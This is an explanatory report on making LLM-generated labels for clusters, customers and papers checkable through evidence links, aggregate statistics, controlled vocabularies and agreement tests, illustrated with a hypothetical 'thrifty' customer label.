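# How to link LLM-generated labels to evidence that experts can check

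## What a short label claims and how it can be checked

Large language models (LLMs) can summarize data with a label, or tag, which is a keyword or short phrase. For example, an LLM might label a batch of customer records "bargain hunters", a patient's notes "suspected sepsis", or a stack of scientific papers "particle physics". Labels can describe single items, groups of items, or learned features, which are patterns that a machine-learning model picks up in training and that initially have no names.

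A two-word label gives an expert nothing to check, so developers often require the model to link each label to its evidence. In this report, a "feature" (as opposed to a "learned feature") is a named, recorded property of the data, such as a blood pressure, a gene or a span of text. An evidence link is a machine-readable pointer from a label to the feature, value or quotation that should support it. A rationale is the reason the model gives for the label, which may include an evidence link. "These customers are careful with money" is a rationale without a link, while "Mean spending 99, against 788 elsewhere" has one if it comes with a pointer to the right column. The pipelines in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* (2026) used an LLM to describe clusters of research papers and saved each description with the cluster's identifier and associated references, so a reader who doubts a description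 can check it against the papers.

### Why people want short labels, and what they give up

Language models are used to write labels mainly because there is often too much material for experts to label by hand. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*, Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 papers from each of four fields and used an algorithm to sort each field into about 100 clusters, or groups of papers that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. People searching a collection like that want the clusters to have readable names. Bibliographic services may have thousands of clusters to name, and one of them, OpenAlex, already uses language models to do it. A bank that receives thousands of complaints also needs labels, so that it can send each complaint to the right desk.

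Model builders also want short names. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), an LLM tags a large body of text, an algorithm groups the tags, and an LLM names each group. The grouping should combine "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" into a single concept. Without the names, a person inspecting the concepts would see dense clusters of numbers.

Murray and colleagues compare two kinds of cluster label. The older kind, which they call a characteristic label, strings together the cluster's most distinctive terms. One cluster of astrophysics papers has a characteristic label of ten terms, including "higgs", "lepton" and "hadron collider". From those terms, ChatGPT produced the descriptive label "Particle physics", which is much nicer to read, but the word "particle" does not appear among the ten terms. A reader can check the characteristic label by searching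 the papers for terms such as "higgs", but has to judge whether "Particle physics" describes them.

Annotators could usually match the short names to their clusters. In a quiz with four candidate labels for each set of papers, they picked the right descriptive label (the short name) 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the field, and the right characteristic label (the string of terms) 70% to 94% of the time. Descriptive labels did better in plant biology and worse in the other three fields. The annotators were the paper's own authors, and they found the task hard. They looked for matching keywords when given the strings of terms, but with the short names they formed an idea of a topic and asked whether the papers belonged to it. A good short name therefore conveys the gist of a cluster but doesn't let readers trace it back to the data.

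### "Thrifty": a label with a real citation

A short label loses more information when it summarizes numbers than when it summarizes text. *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets a user draw a loop around a cluster on a plot and has an LLM describe how the selected points differ from the rest. One of the paper's datasets covers 2,212 customers with 31 attributes, in four clusters. Customers in Cluster 2 spend 99 on average, compared with 788 for the other customers, and earn about 30,000, compared with about 60,000. The paper describes them as younger, low-income families with minimal spending.

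Suppose the model had instead tagged Cluster 2 "thrifty" and cited the paper's spending figure of 99. Anyone could look up that figure and see that it is low. But thrift means spending less than you could, and in the paper's data these households have half the income of the others, so low income explains the figure as well as thrift does.

The fact that income falls by half while spending falls to an eighth is only weak support for the label "thrifty", because spending in this dataset rises much faster than income. Cluster 1 earns 75,000 against 45,000 for the rest and spends 1,385 against 388, which is 1.7 times the income and 3.6 times the spending. If the same relation held throughout, doubling a household's income would multiply its spending by between five and six. This is a rough calculation from cluster averages, but it leaves only a modest part of the drop in spending for thrift to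 explain, and having children at home could explain that part too.

The column definitions give further reason to doubt the "thrifty" tag. *Customer Personality Analysis*, a student project page on the same data, defines income as yearly household income and lists columns for two years of spending on goods such as wine, fruit, meat and fish. A family that buys little wine may be careless with money in every other way. Justifying "thrifty" would require comparing these customers with other households on similar incomes, and the cited figure contains no such comparison. The mistake could also matter to a shop, because a better offer might tempt thrifty customers, while poor customers may have nothing more to spend.

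### Four questions to ask of a label

"Is this label backed by evidence?" turns out to be several questions at once, and "thrifty" gets a different answer to each.

| Name | Question | Answer for "thrifty" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid citation | Does the cited item exist, and does it match the record? | Yes, mean spending is 99 |
| Support | Does the cited item, read correctly, give good reason to accept the label? | No, low income explains it as well |
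| Fit | Does the label pick out the right cases and leave out the others? | Probably |
| Faithfulness | Did the cited item lead the model to the label? | Nobody can tell from the label and the figure alone |

An evidence link is often valid without supporting its label. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) describes a review of 257 papers in which reviewers compared every LLM-proposed tag with the paper's text and the tag's written definition. They did not accept a tag if the paper mentioned the concern only in passing, although a link to that mention would have been valid because the words do appear in the paper. Conversely, a mostly accurate description can cite wrong evidence. In one LangLasso trial on bank customers, an otherwise mostly accurate LLM description gave a feature the value −1 when its actual mean was 0.36.

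A label can be true of a cluster but too vague to distinguish it from others. "Low spending" fairly describes Cluster 2, given its spending of 99 against 788, but Cluster 3 in the same data also has lower spending than the rest, so the label doesn't separate the two. Murray and colleagues treat this as a persistent risk of labelling clusters one at a time, because the model has no information about the other clusters.

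People can measure how well labels fit by hiding which group each case came from and asking someone to sort the cases using only the labels. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) had an LLM write titles and descriptions for 64 clusters of text, then had an LLM assign held-out texts to clusters using only those labels. It was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. It is unclear from this score whether the errors came from poor labels or overlapping clusters.

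"Thrifty" would probably do well on a test like this. Someone who had to match it to one of the four customer clusters would look for low spenders and find Cluster 2. The match would be correct even though the tag is wrong about why these customers spend so little, so support needs to be checked even when the fit score is good.

A label can also fit the data well but tell an expert nothing new, or pick out different cases when a person applies it instead of an LLM. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) examined an earlier method in which an LLM proposes named concepts for sorting texts. One concept, "mention of athlete or sports team", was enough by itself to distinguish sports news from other news with a balanced accuracy of 97.2% (the average of the scores on sports and non-sports articles), but it only restates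 the question. On a sarcasm dataset, the method's concepts, such as "mock sincerity", had predictive value when an LLM applied them, but people who independently applied the same definitions agreed only weakly. Their Cohen's kappa averaged 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

A citation can support an answer without being faithful, that is, without the model having used the cited document to reach the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that is asked for the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" and cites the nightlife document, the source is real but does not support the answer. If it cites the document about the capital, the source supports the answer, but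 the model may have answered from its training and attached the document afterwards because it agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and the output looks the same as when the model did use the document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives a medical example, in which a system answers a question about drug interactions from memory, then adds a citation that happens to confirm the answer.

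In the reverse case, a citation is faithful but unsupported: the model relied on the cited evidence, but that evidence doesn't justify the label. Wallat and colleagues' definition excludes this case, because they count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. For labels, it is more useful to separate support from causal effect, because a model can rely on bad evidence. If the low spending figure led the model to produce "thrifty", the citation correctly identifies the evidence the model used, even though the inference was poor.

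### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Concern about faithfulness predates LLM citations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticized researchers for conflating two qualities when judging explanations of a model's output: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasons. A persuasive but false explanation may be the worst kind, worse than one nobody believes.

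Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with an explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify, and they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is instead of grading it pass or fail.

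A label can also be plausible without being supported. "Thrifty", with its 99, is plausible because most readers would accept it, but it is supported only if they have good reason to.

Which of the four questions to ask depends on what you want to know. A marketing analyst who wants a true statement about customers needs valid citations, then support and fit. If the figures show that Cluster 2 is a group of low-income families, the analyst can use the label however the model arrived at it. An auditor needs faithfulness as well. Suppose a bank's model tags loan applicants "high risk" and cites their debts. Even if the debts are real and justify the tag, the auditor still needs to know whether the model would have tagged the same people because of their postcode.

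### The dispute over visible sources

Evidence links are useful because they make errors easy to find. If a label reads "thrifty, mean spending 99", an analyst can spot within a minute that income is missing, whereas "thrifty" alone leaves the analyst to work out what the label might mean. Wallat and colleagues have doubts about faithfulness but accept that citations make generated claims easier to verify. Buchmüller and colleagues favour descriptions with exact figures partly because a reader can verify them.

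Sceptics answer that a citation can also make a claim look trustworthy without being checked. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about readers in dense technical fields who cannot easily check a source and who trust the answer more because it cites one. They point out that checking the output afterwards can show whether a source could support the claim, but not whether it caused the model to make the claim. They looked inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while it answered simple one-fact questions, and concluded that its decision to cite relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in the question and the document. A study of one small model on such questions is weak evidence about LLMs in general, but it does show that a citation can come from a much simpler process than reading the source.

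The disagreement is about whether readers judge support for themselves and do it well. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a result for each side. Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw an assistant's answers and sources. But when the assistant contradicted a physician who was right, the physician kept their answer in 92% of cases where no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, and in only 34.8% where one did. The last two percentages are imprecise because they come from only 25 and 23 decisions. Still, the problem the sceptics describe appeared even though the participants were physicians working in dermatology, answering dermatology questions, with instructions to rate every source.

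## Summarising the data the model labels from

The raw customer table has one row per household, so a label can cite "mean spending 99" only after that mean has been computed. The model can calculate it from the rows while writing the label, or ordinary code can calculate it beforehand and put it in the prompt. Code is usually better for numerical data because it does the arithmetic reliably and leaves a stored figure that the label can cite.

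An aggregate is a figure computed over a group, such as a mean, a share or a quartile. Aggregates replace raw rows when there are too many for the model to read or add up. They also describe a reference group, the items the model compares each new item with, so that "high" and "low" mean the same thing across labels.

Models have been poor at doing this adding up themselves. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which a model must judge many pieces of text one by one and then combine the results. The frontier models of the time struggled even with inputs of moderate length. Newer models may well do better, but even if a model adds perfectly, an expert can't look up the figure unless the model saves it somewhere.

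### From rows to a prompt

Someone first has to choose the reference group. The usual choice is everything outside the group being labelled, as in LangLasso. This works for asking what is unusual about a cluster, but the label "thrifty" calls for a comparison with other households on similar incomes, and a blood test may call for one with patients of the same age and sex. The record should state the reference group beside every figure, because readers can't interpret "low" without it.

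Code then computes the same aggregates for both groups: the number of items, the number of missing values, the mean, the spread, the quartiles and, for categories, the share in each. Someone who knows the data should look at the columns before this step. For example, the bank data that Buchmüller and colleagues used has a column for the days since the bank last contacted a customer, where −1 means "never contacted". The mean of 0.36, which one description misreported as −1, therefore mixes these codes with real counts of days. A label could cite this mean correctly and still mislead readers about how recently the bank contacted its customers.

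Even a modest table gives more comparisons than a short label can use, and learned features can run to thousands: *Glyph* (2026), which learns features from clinical data, reports tests with dictionaries of up to 16,384 of them. So the next step is to rank the features by how far they separate the group from the reference group. One common measure is the standardised mean difference, which expresses the gap between two means in units of spread:

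d = (mean of group − mean of reference group) / s, where s = √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Dividing by s puts quantities measured in euros, years and millimetres on one scale. A d of −1 means the group's average is about one standard deviation below the reference group's.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares whole distributions instead of averages. If F(x) is the share of a group with values at or below x, then

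D = the largest value of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| over all x

D runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. It can show differences that comparing the means would not. For example, if a group has the values 10, 10, 30 and 30 and the reference group has 20, 20, 20 and 20, the means are equal, so d is 0. But half the first group lies at or below 10 and none of the reference group does, so D is 0.5.

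The KS statistic D has no sign, so the prompt also needs the means or medians to show which group is higher. D is also meant for values that have an order. LangLasso computes it for categories as well, but for a category like "island" the result can depend on the order in which the islands are listed. It is safer to compare each island's share between the groups.

Quartiles of a reference group turn the numbers into words. A value below the 25th percentile (Q25) is "low", a value above the 75th (Q75) is "high", and anything between is "typical". *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for features of brain tumour scans, with quartiles from 611 cases, and cautions that the words describe a value's position among those cases and do not reflect biological cut-offs.

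The caution applies everywhere, because under this rule about a quarter of the reference group is "high" no matter how similar its members are. If everyone's temperature were between 36.5 and 36.9 degrees, about a quarter of the temperatures would still be "high". The original value should therefore stay next to the word.

The rule can also label a group "typical" when it differs a good deal from everyone else, because averaging pulls the group's mean towards the middle. It helps to report the share of members below Q25 as well, which would be about 25% if the group were like the rest. If code recalculates the quartiles every month, a household can lose its "high spending" tag without spending less, so it is better to keep the quartiles fixed and record the date they were calculated.

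Finally, the prompt lists each remaining feature with its definition, its values in the group and the reference group, and a comparison of the two.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A cluster contains four low-income households, which spent 80, 90, 100 and 130. The data includes twelve other households. Four also have low incomes and spent 70, 90, 110 and 130. The remaining eight have high incomes and spent 500, 600, 700 and so on up to 1,200.

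| | Compared with all twelve others | Compared with the four on low incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Means | 100 against 600 | 100 against 100 |
| Standardised mean difference (d) | −1.7 | 0 |
| KS statistic (D) | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Q25 and Q75 of the reference group | 120 and 950 | 80 and 120 |
| Word for the cluster's mean | low | typical |

In the middle column, the standard deviations are about 22 for the cluster and 418 for the other twelve households, so s is about 296 and (100 − 600) / 296 = −1.7. The gap between the two distributions is widest at 130. All four cluster households spent 130 or less, but only four of the other twelve did, so the gap is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. In the right-hand column, 0.25 is one household out of four.

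The cluster's mean is 100 in both columns. These households spend little compared with everybody, but an ordinary amount compared with households on similar incomes, so the evidence no longer supports the label "thrifty". A model given only the first comparison could not have discovered this, however well it reasoned.

### Statistics against raw rows: the LangLasso test

Buchmüller and colleagues tried three ways of describing a selected cluster to GPT-5-mini, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-5. In the statistics version, code supplied measures such as the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and KS statistic of each numerical feature, and the counts and a KS statistic for each category. In the subsample version, the model received 20% of the raw rows from inside and outside the cluster, and in the full version it received every row. Each prompt also described the dataset and asked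 for a short summary and three to five bullet points, in under 200 words.

The tests used four datasets: 333 penguins with 6 attributes, 11,162 bank customers with 18, 7,499 foods with 12, and the 2,212 shop customers with 31. The full version failed on two of them, including the bank table of about 200,000 values, because the data exceeded the model's input limit.

The statistics version gave exact figures. For bank customers who took out a deposit, it reported calls of 537 seconds, against 223 for the others, and balances of €1,804, against €1,280. It also repeatedly found that people without a housing loan subscribed more often (57% against 36.6%). The subsample version missed the housing-loan pattern and tended to describe the patterns it found with words like "more often".

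A second test on the bank data used one hand-picked cluster and three trials. Given statistics, the model reported the same average balance every time, €780.82 against €1,612.26, and correctly stated that 100% of the selected customers had a personal loan. Given the subsample, it described the loan only as "very common", and one of its three descriptions left out the balance, although balance clearly separated the cluster. On the shop data, the model given the subsample occasionally added themes that the data didn't support, such as a stronger response to promotions.

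When the full version did run, its text was more readable but less precise. It described one shop cluster as containing "many high-income couples without children", which is correct but omits the size of the income gap.

Much of this result arises because copying a number is easier than computing one. Buchmüller and colleagues checked the descriptions partly against the same statistics that the statistics version had in its prompt, which gave that version a large advantage on exactness. This is fine for evidence links, since a checker wants the number in the label to match the number on file. The result is weaker evidence that the model chose the right features to describe. On the bank data, neither version mentioned age, which an earlier human analysis had examined, and the statistics version mentioned university-level education only once.

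The evaluation was also qualitative. The researchers compared the outputs with feature distributions and earlier human analyses, but they ran no user study and had no expert panel rate the outputs. They also tested only one small model, which had to do arithmetic without running code. A model that can run code over the rows could compute its own aggregates, and might do as well as the statistics version.

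In the food data, the model described one cluster as having higher "mineral and fat-related values", grouping calcium and sodium as minerals without being told to. The grouping helps readers, but no column records "minerals", so a label like this has to link to calcium and sodium separately.

### Which inputs help with clusters of papers

Text can be summarised by the terms that are common in one group and rare elsewhere. Murray and colleagues scored the noun phrases in each cluster of papers by how often they occur in that cluster and how few of the other clusters contain them, a score called TF-IDF. The other clusters are the reference group here. The prompt contained the 12 top-scoring terms, the three most frequent journals, and the titles of the three papers with the most citations relative to their field.

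Murray and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt and measured how much the labels changed in meaning. Removing the journals or the instruction to act as a librarian made little difference. Keeping only the key terms changed the labels somewhat. Keeping only the titles changed them most, more than replacing GPT-4o with the much older GPT-3.5 did.

Measuring how much the labels change doesn't show which are better, but a separate count of vague labels gives some idea. When the prompt contained only titles, an average of 2.25 to 6.4 of the roughly 100 labels per run failed a check for vagueness, depending on the field. When the prompt included the key terms, the average was never above 0.25. The check probably favours key terms a little, since it compares each label with a summary of the cluster's distinguishing characteristics, but the gap is large.

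Titles alone are a poor summary of a cluster because a paper may be highly cited for reasons unrelated to the cluster's topic. One cluster of artificial intelligence papers is about diagnosing faults in equipment, and its key terms include "fault tree" and "defect detection". Its three most-cited papers, however, are general surveys of deep learning and automated machine learning. Given only the titles, the model labelled the cluster "Review of Deep Learning and AutoML Techniques". Given all the inputs, it wrote "Intelligent Fault Diagnosis and Detection Systems". The first label misdescribes the cluster, even though three real papers from the cluster could be cited to support it.

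Too few key terms can also mislead the model. Given only the top term, "extraction", it labelled a cluster of plant-chemistry papers "Data Extraction Techniques". With four terms, the label was "Natural Product Bioactivity Evaluation", and with eight it was "Phytochemical Extraction and Bioactivity Studies". Labels from 12 terms were close to those from 16, and Murray and colleagues chose 12, though they expect the right number to depend on the task.

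Choosing terms for a cluster requires an existing cluster. *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?* tests whether the LLM can form the clusters too. It rebuilds the collections of papers behind 100 published reviews and compares six pipelines that give the model progressively more of the structure. An algorithm formed the reference clusters from either shared references or direct citations between papers. To score a pipeline, software assigned each paper to the description it most resembled and compared the resulting groups with the algorithm's clusters. The score is the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

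| Pipeline | What the LLM received | Median score, shared references | Median score, direct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | The search query only | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Corpus | All papers, ungrouped | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Corpus-select | All papers, ungrouped; it picks the relevant ones first | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Labeled | All papers, sorted into clusters | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Labeled-select | Sorted papers; it picks the relevant ones first | 0.15 | 0.30 |
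| Ranked | The ten most central papers of each cluster | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Showing the model all the papers raised the scores only a little, while showing it the clusters roughly doubled them. Part of that increase was to be expected, because the score measures how well descriptions match the algorithm's clusters, and only the last three pipelines had seen those clusters. Human-written descriptions scored 0.05 on the shared-reference clusters, so the score doesn't measure overall quality. Similarity to the human wording was no better as a guide, since it was high for all six pipelines, including the one that had seen no papers.

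In a small human check, consistent with the scores, two evaluators read 25 descriptions from each pipeline and preferred those from Ranked. They placed the human-written descriptions below those from the three structured pipelines and above those from Blind.

Differences in selection probably explain why Ranked did well on a few papers, while the few highly cited papers that Murray and colleagues used were misleading. They picked papers by citations relative to the whole field, whereas Ranked picks them by the strength of their links within the cluster and supplies ten papers instead of three titles. If a prompt has room for only some of the items, they should be the ones most typical of the group.

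The best amount of evidence also depends on how the clusters were formed. Clusters based on shared references tend to be broad, with themes spread over many papers, and the full sorted set did best for them on the score above. Clusters based on direct citations concentrate around a few central works, and ten papers were enough to describe them. In *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, increasing the number of papers from 10 to 20 to 40 did not consistently improve the descriptions.

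### What the summaries leave out

An average can hide subgroups. One of the penguin clusters in the LangLasso test mixed several species, but the model given statistics reported only "broad variability". For another cluster, which contained one species from three islands, it did report the even split. Island was one of the six attributes, so its counts were in the prompt, while species was the class label and probably was not included. The other two versions, which used the raw rows, also missed the mix of species. A subgroup is easiest to find when code has counted it, so it is worth splitting each cluster again and checking whether the parts look alike before asking for one label.

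When features are correlated, one fact can fill several places on the list. Of the 12 key terms for a plant-biology cluster in the study by Murray and colleagues, five contain the word "abscisic", the name of a plant hormone. An expert who sees all five cited may take them for five pieces of evidence. Giving the model only one feature from each correlated set would reduce this repetition, but it can also remove evidence against a label. In the shop data, income and spending rise together, and a program that dropped income as redundant would remove the feature that casts doubt on "thrifty".

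Small groups can differ greatly by chance. For groups of n and m items, chance alone pushes D above approximately 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m)) about 5% of the time, by a common approximation. With 200 and 800 items, that threshold is 0.11. With the four and twelve households in the invented example, it is 0.79 (the approximation is rough at this size), so the D of 0.67 could be luck. The test also finds differences between clusters too easily, because clustering on the same features that the test compares guarantees some difference. Murray and colleagues aimed for clusters of at least 20 papers. Whatever the minimum, the group's size belongs in the prompt and next to the label.

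Finally, if the ranking removes a feature, a label can't cite that feature's value as evidence. Ranking features one at a time also overlooks those that matter only in combination, such as spending relative to income. The model may still mention a feature that was removed. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a generated explanation of a loan decision gave the borrower's age as a reason, although age was not among the four factors supplied. It therefore makes sense to keep the full table of aggregates, including the removed features, and to tell the expert how many features the model was given.

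## Choosing and defining the permitted labels

Given the same table of figures, a model might call a cluster "thrifty" in one run and "frugal" or "careful with money" in the next. An expert then has to work out whether these mean the same thing before checking any of them. A controlled vocabulary (a fixed list of permitted labels, each with one meaning) removes that problem. It also stops the model from naming anything the list doesn't cover.

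### Free labels, a closed list, or both

A team can let the model write any label, give it a closed list to pick from, or collect free-form labels and then map them to a list.

| | Consistency | Counting | Findings nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labels | Wording varies between items and between runs | Unreliable, because synonyms split one count into several | The model can name them |
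| Closed list | The words stay the same, though the model may apply them unevenly | Simple | The model has to squeeze them into an existing label |
| Free proposals, then a list | The words stay the same after mapping | Simple | Common ones get a label, but rare ones can vanish in the merging |

People who choose their own labels have the same problem as models. *AstroMLab 5* (Ting, Accomazzi and colleagues, 2025) examined the keywords that astronomers choose for their own papers. "Galaxies: evolution" appeared on 16,321 papers, while other keywords named a single star or gamma-ray burst. After the researchers dropped keywords with fewer than 10 papers, 38% of the remaining 6,909 still appeared on only 10 to 20 papers each. Anyone who counts papers on a topic by keyword will miss many of them.

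Biologists have a similar problem with names for cells. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, point out that most existing knowledge about cell types sits in research papers as free text, which is hard to combine with new measurements. The Cell Ontology is a controlled vocabulary of 3,228 terms, each with an identifier. It attaches referenced definitions and synonyms to the terms, so a search for "type II pneumocyte" finds "pulmonary alveolar type 2 cell". The terms also form a hierarchy, so CELLxGENE, a large database that requires them, can combine data carrying more than 60 different T-cell labels on one page about human T cells. With free-text labels, someone would have to guess all the names to find the same data.

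If a field already has a list like this, it makes sense to use it. Otherwise the third option is usually the best start, because nobody can write a good list before seeing what the data contain.

### Building the list

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) builds a list of nine labels from open-ended proposals. The data are 2,464 criteria from checklists for grading AI agents on investment-banking tasks, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A program called a verifier checks whether the agent's work meets each criterion. The labels describe what the verifier must be able to do, such as recompute a figure or inspect a layout.

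An LLM first read each criterion and freely proposed one to three labels of four to eight words. It also wrote a short rationale, which had to begin with "the verifier needs to" and quote a phrase, number or section name from the criterion. If a criterion asks for a figure "within ±5% of $102.1bn", the rationale might quote that range. A program can confirm that the quoted words are in the criterion, but a person still has to judge whether they call for the proposed label.

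The next step was to merge synonyms. Software converted each distinct label into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorted the labels into 80 small clusters. An LLM named the clusters and merged them into a final list of 8 to 10 labels. Each cluster had to go to exactly one final label, and each final label had to cover between 2% and 40% of the criteria.

The 2% floor keeps the list of labels short but can hide rare findings. In a set of 2,464 criteria, a kind of check that dominated only 40 would have to be merged with the most similar label. That may be acceptable for grading spreadsheets, but in patient notes or safety complaints the rare cases may matter most, so a team should read the small clusters before merging them. Similarly, if no label may exceed 40%, the final shares can't show that one kind of check makes up half the work.

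While merging, the LLM also wrote a codebook entry for each label. Each entry contained a definition, a sign that a verifier has the ability, an example, and non-examples that point to a neighbouring label. If someone could plausibly confuse two labels, at least one of their entries had to explain the difference.

Dücker and colleagues then froze the list and had the LLM relabel every criterion using only the exact names on it, with the most relevant label first. Relabelling is worthwhile because the model wrote its first proposals before the list existed. A proposal may have been put in a cluster because of its wording, and the final label's definition may not fit the criterion at all.

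Fixing the labels let the researchers compare error rates across kinds of work. Their own verifier, Gandalf, was wrong on 4.8% of the criteria that involve checking a stated figure and 16.1% of those that involve judging visual presentation. Thousands of free-form labels would have left most groups too small to compare.

The rule about quoting the criterion applied only to the first proposals, and the relabelling step returned labels without any rationale. The labels that people use therefore have no supporting quotation. Asking for the quotation again during relabelling would fix this.

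### The same method with 9,999 labels

Ting and colleagues used a similar method on 408,590 astrophysics papers. An LLM proposed about ten concepts for each paper, and software merged them into 10,000 clusters, each with a single description. The researchers also tried 3,000 and 30,000 clusters and found 10,000 the most useful. They reviewed all 10,000 entries by hand and removed one, which came from failed text recognition.

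Removing one entry from a list of 10,000 is not strong evidence that the other 9,999 are distinct. A careful person can compare all 36 pairs in a list of nine labels in an afternoon, but a list of 9,999 has about 50 million pairs. For a long list, it is more practical to compare each entry with its few nearest neighbours, which software can find from the embeddings.

The review also covered only the vocabulary, not how the model applied it. The dataset contains 3.8 million links between papers and concepts, and Ting and colleagues advise users to treat them with appropriate scrutiny. Each paper's labels are the merged versions of the concepts the model first proposed for it. If a paper uses Monte Carlo simulations but the model listed ten other things, it is missing from the count for "Monte Carlo Simulations". The figure of 13,671 papers for that concept is therefore best read as the number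 for which the model listed the method as a key contribution. Relabelling from the closed list, as Dücker and colleagues did, would reduce this problem, but 9,999 definitions make a very long prompt. A team would probably have to retrieve a few dozen candidate concepts for each paper first.

### Why a name needs a definition

Two of the nine labels for verifiers are "verify literal data point accuracy" and "audit quantitative metric calculation". From the names alone, a coder could put almost any criterion about a number under either label. The definitions help a good deal, because the first label is for confirming that a constant matches the source and the second is for recomputing a figure from its inputs.

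Some cases are still unclear. Suppose the $102.1bn in the earlier example is a company's value. An analyst calculates that figure, which suggests the second label, but the criterion states the expected result, so the verifier could just compare two numbers. Codebooks tend to grow as people disagree over cases like this and add rules to settle them. Here, the entry needs a rule such as "use the calculation label for every derived figure, even if the criterion states the answer".

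Here is how an entry might look for the label "thrifty", using the quartiles and reference groups from the data summary.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Spends little for its income |
| Definition | More than half the group's households spend less than the 25th percentile (Q25) of other households in the same income band |
| Required evidence | The share of households below Q25, the income band and the number of households |
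| Include | A high-income group in which 70% of households fall below the Q25 for high incomes |
| Exclude | A low-income group that spends little only in comparison with richer households; use "low spending" |
| If income is missing | Give no label |

The cluster in the earlier invented example would not qualify as "thrifty", because none of its households spent less than 80, the Q25 for other low-income households. Defining the label by a threshold lets experts dispute and change that threshold, which they couldn't do if "thrifty" had no definition.

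The entry also has a longer name because "thrifty" suggests a motive that spending data can't show. A single noun such as "spending" doesn't tell the reader whether the group spends a lot or a little, or compared with whom. Dücker and colleagues guarded against such names by requiring at least four words and a mention of what the verifier inspects. Their prompt gives "accuracy" as an example of a label that is too generic, "recompute" as one that is too vague, and "numeric value recomputation" as a good one. A name is too short if a reader can't think of an item that wouldn't fit it. Names don't need to be very long if the definition is close at hand. The astrophysics concepts have names of three or four words, each with a description of about 100 words written by the model.

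An entry should also state where its evidence applies. The gene Lhx1, for example, is a good marker for Cajal-Retzius cells, a type of brain cell, within the mouse hippocampus, but it doesn't single them out across the whole brain. Partly for this reason, Tan and colleagues don't try to store every marker in the Cell Ontology. The ontology defines most cell types by their structure, function and molecular properties, and other databases record which markers work in which tissue.

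### Testing a definition with two coders

A clear definition should lead different people to the same answer. The usual test has two coders apply it to the same items without consulting each other. The share of items on which they agree can be misleading, because two people who both say "no" most of the time will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

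Suppose two coders decide whether a label applies to each of 100 items. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 65. Only the first coder says yes to another 10, and only the second says yes to the remaining 5. They agree on 85 items, so observed agreement is 0.85.

The first coder said yes to 30 items and the second to 25. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said yes with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both no with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is therefore 0.60, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. This means the coders achieved a little under two-thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance.

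Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If two coders both say yes to one item, both say no to 95, and each says yes to two items that the other rejects, they agree on 96% of the items but kappa is only 0.31. They agreed on just one of the five items that either coder marked yes. For a label this rare, a team needs many more items, or a sample with extra items that are likely to have the label, before kappa is informative.

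For example, two of the bankers who judged the 2,464 criteria independently decided whether the agent's work met each one. They agreed on pass or fail 92.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.82. But Dücker and colleagues report no such test for the nine capability labels, so it is unclear whether two people would assign those labels the same way.

### What agreement costs in accuracy

Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the "mock sincerity" example, built their method around this test. One LLM looks at pairs of similar texts with different outcomes, such as a sarcastic post and a sincere one, and proposes a yes-or-no concept with a rule for applying it. Two other LLMs from different companies then apply the rule separately. The method keeps the concept only if the kappa between these two LLMs' labels is at least 0.70 and the concept improves predictions on texts held back for testing.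 Some rules are search patterns, for instance to find a final game score. Others require reading the text, for instance to judge whether it invokes a law without telling a personal story.

The researchers then recruited 194 people to check concepts from two tasks. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts.

| Average kappa | New method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
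| Between people, science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| LLM against the majority of people, sarcasm | 0.99 | 0.26 |
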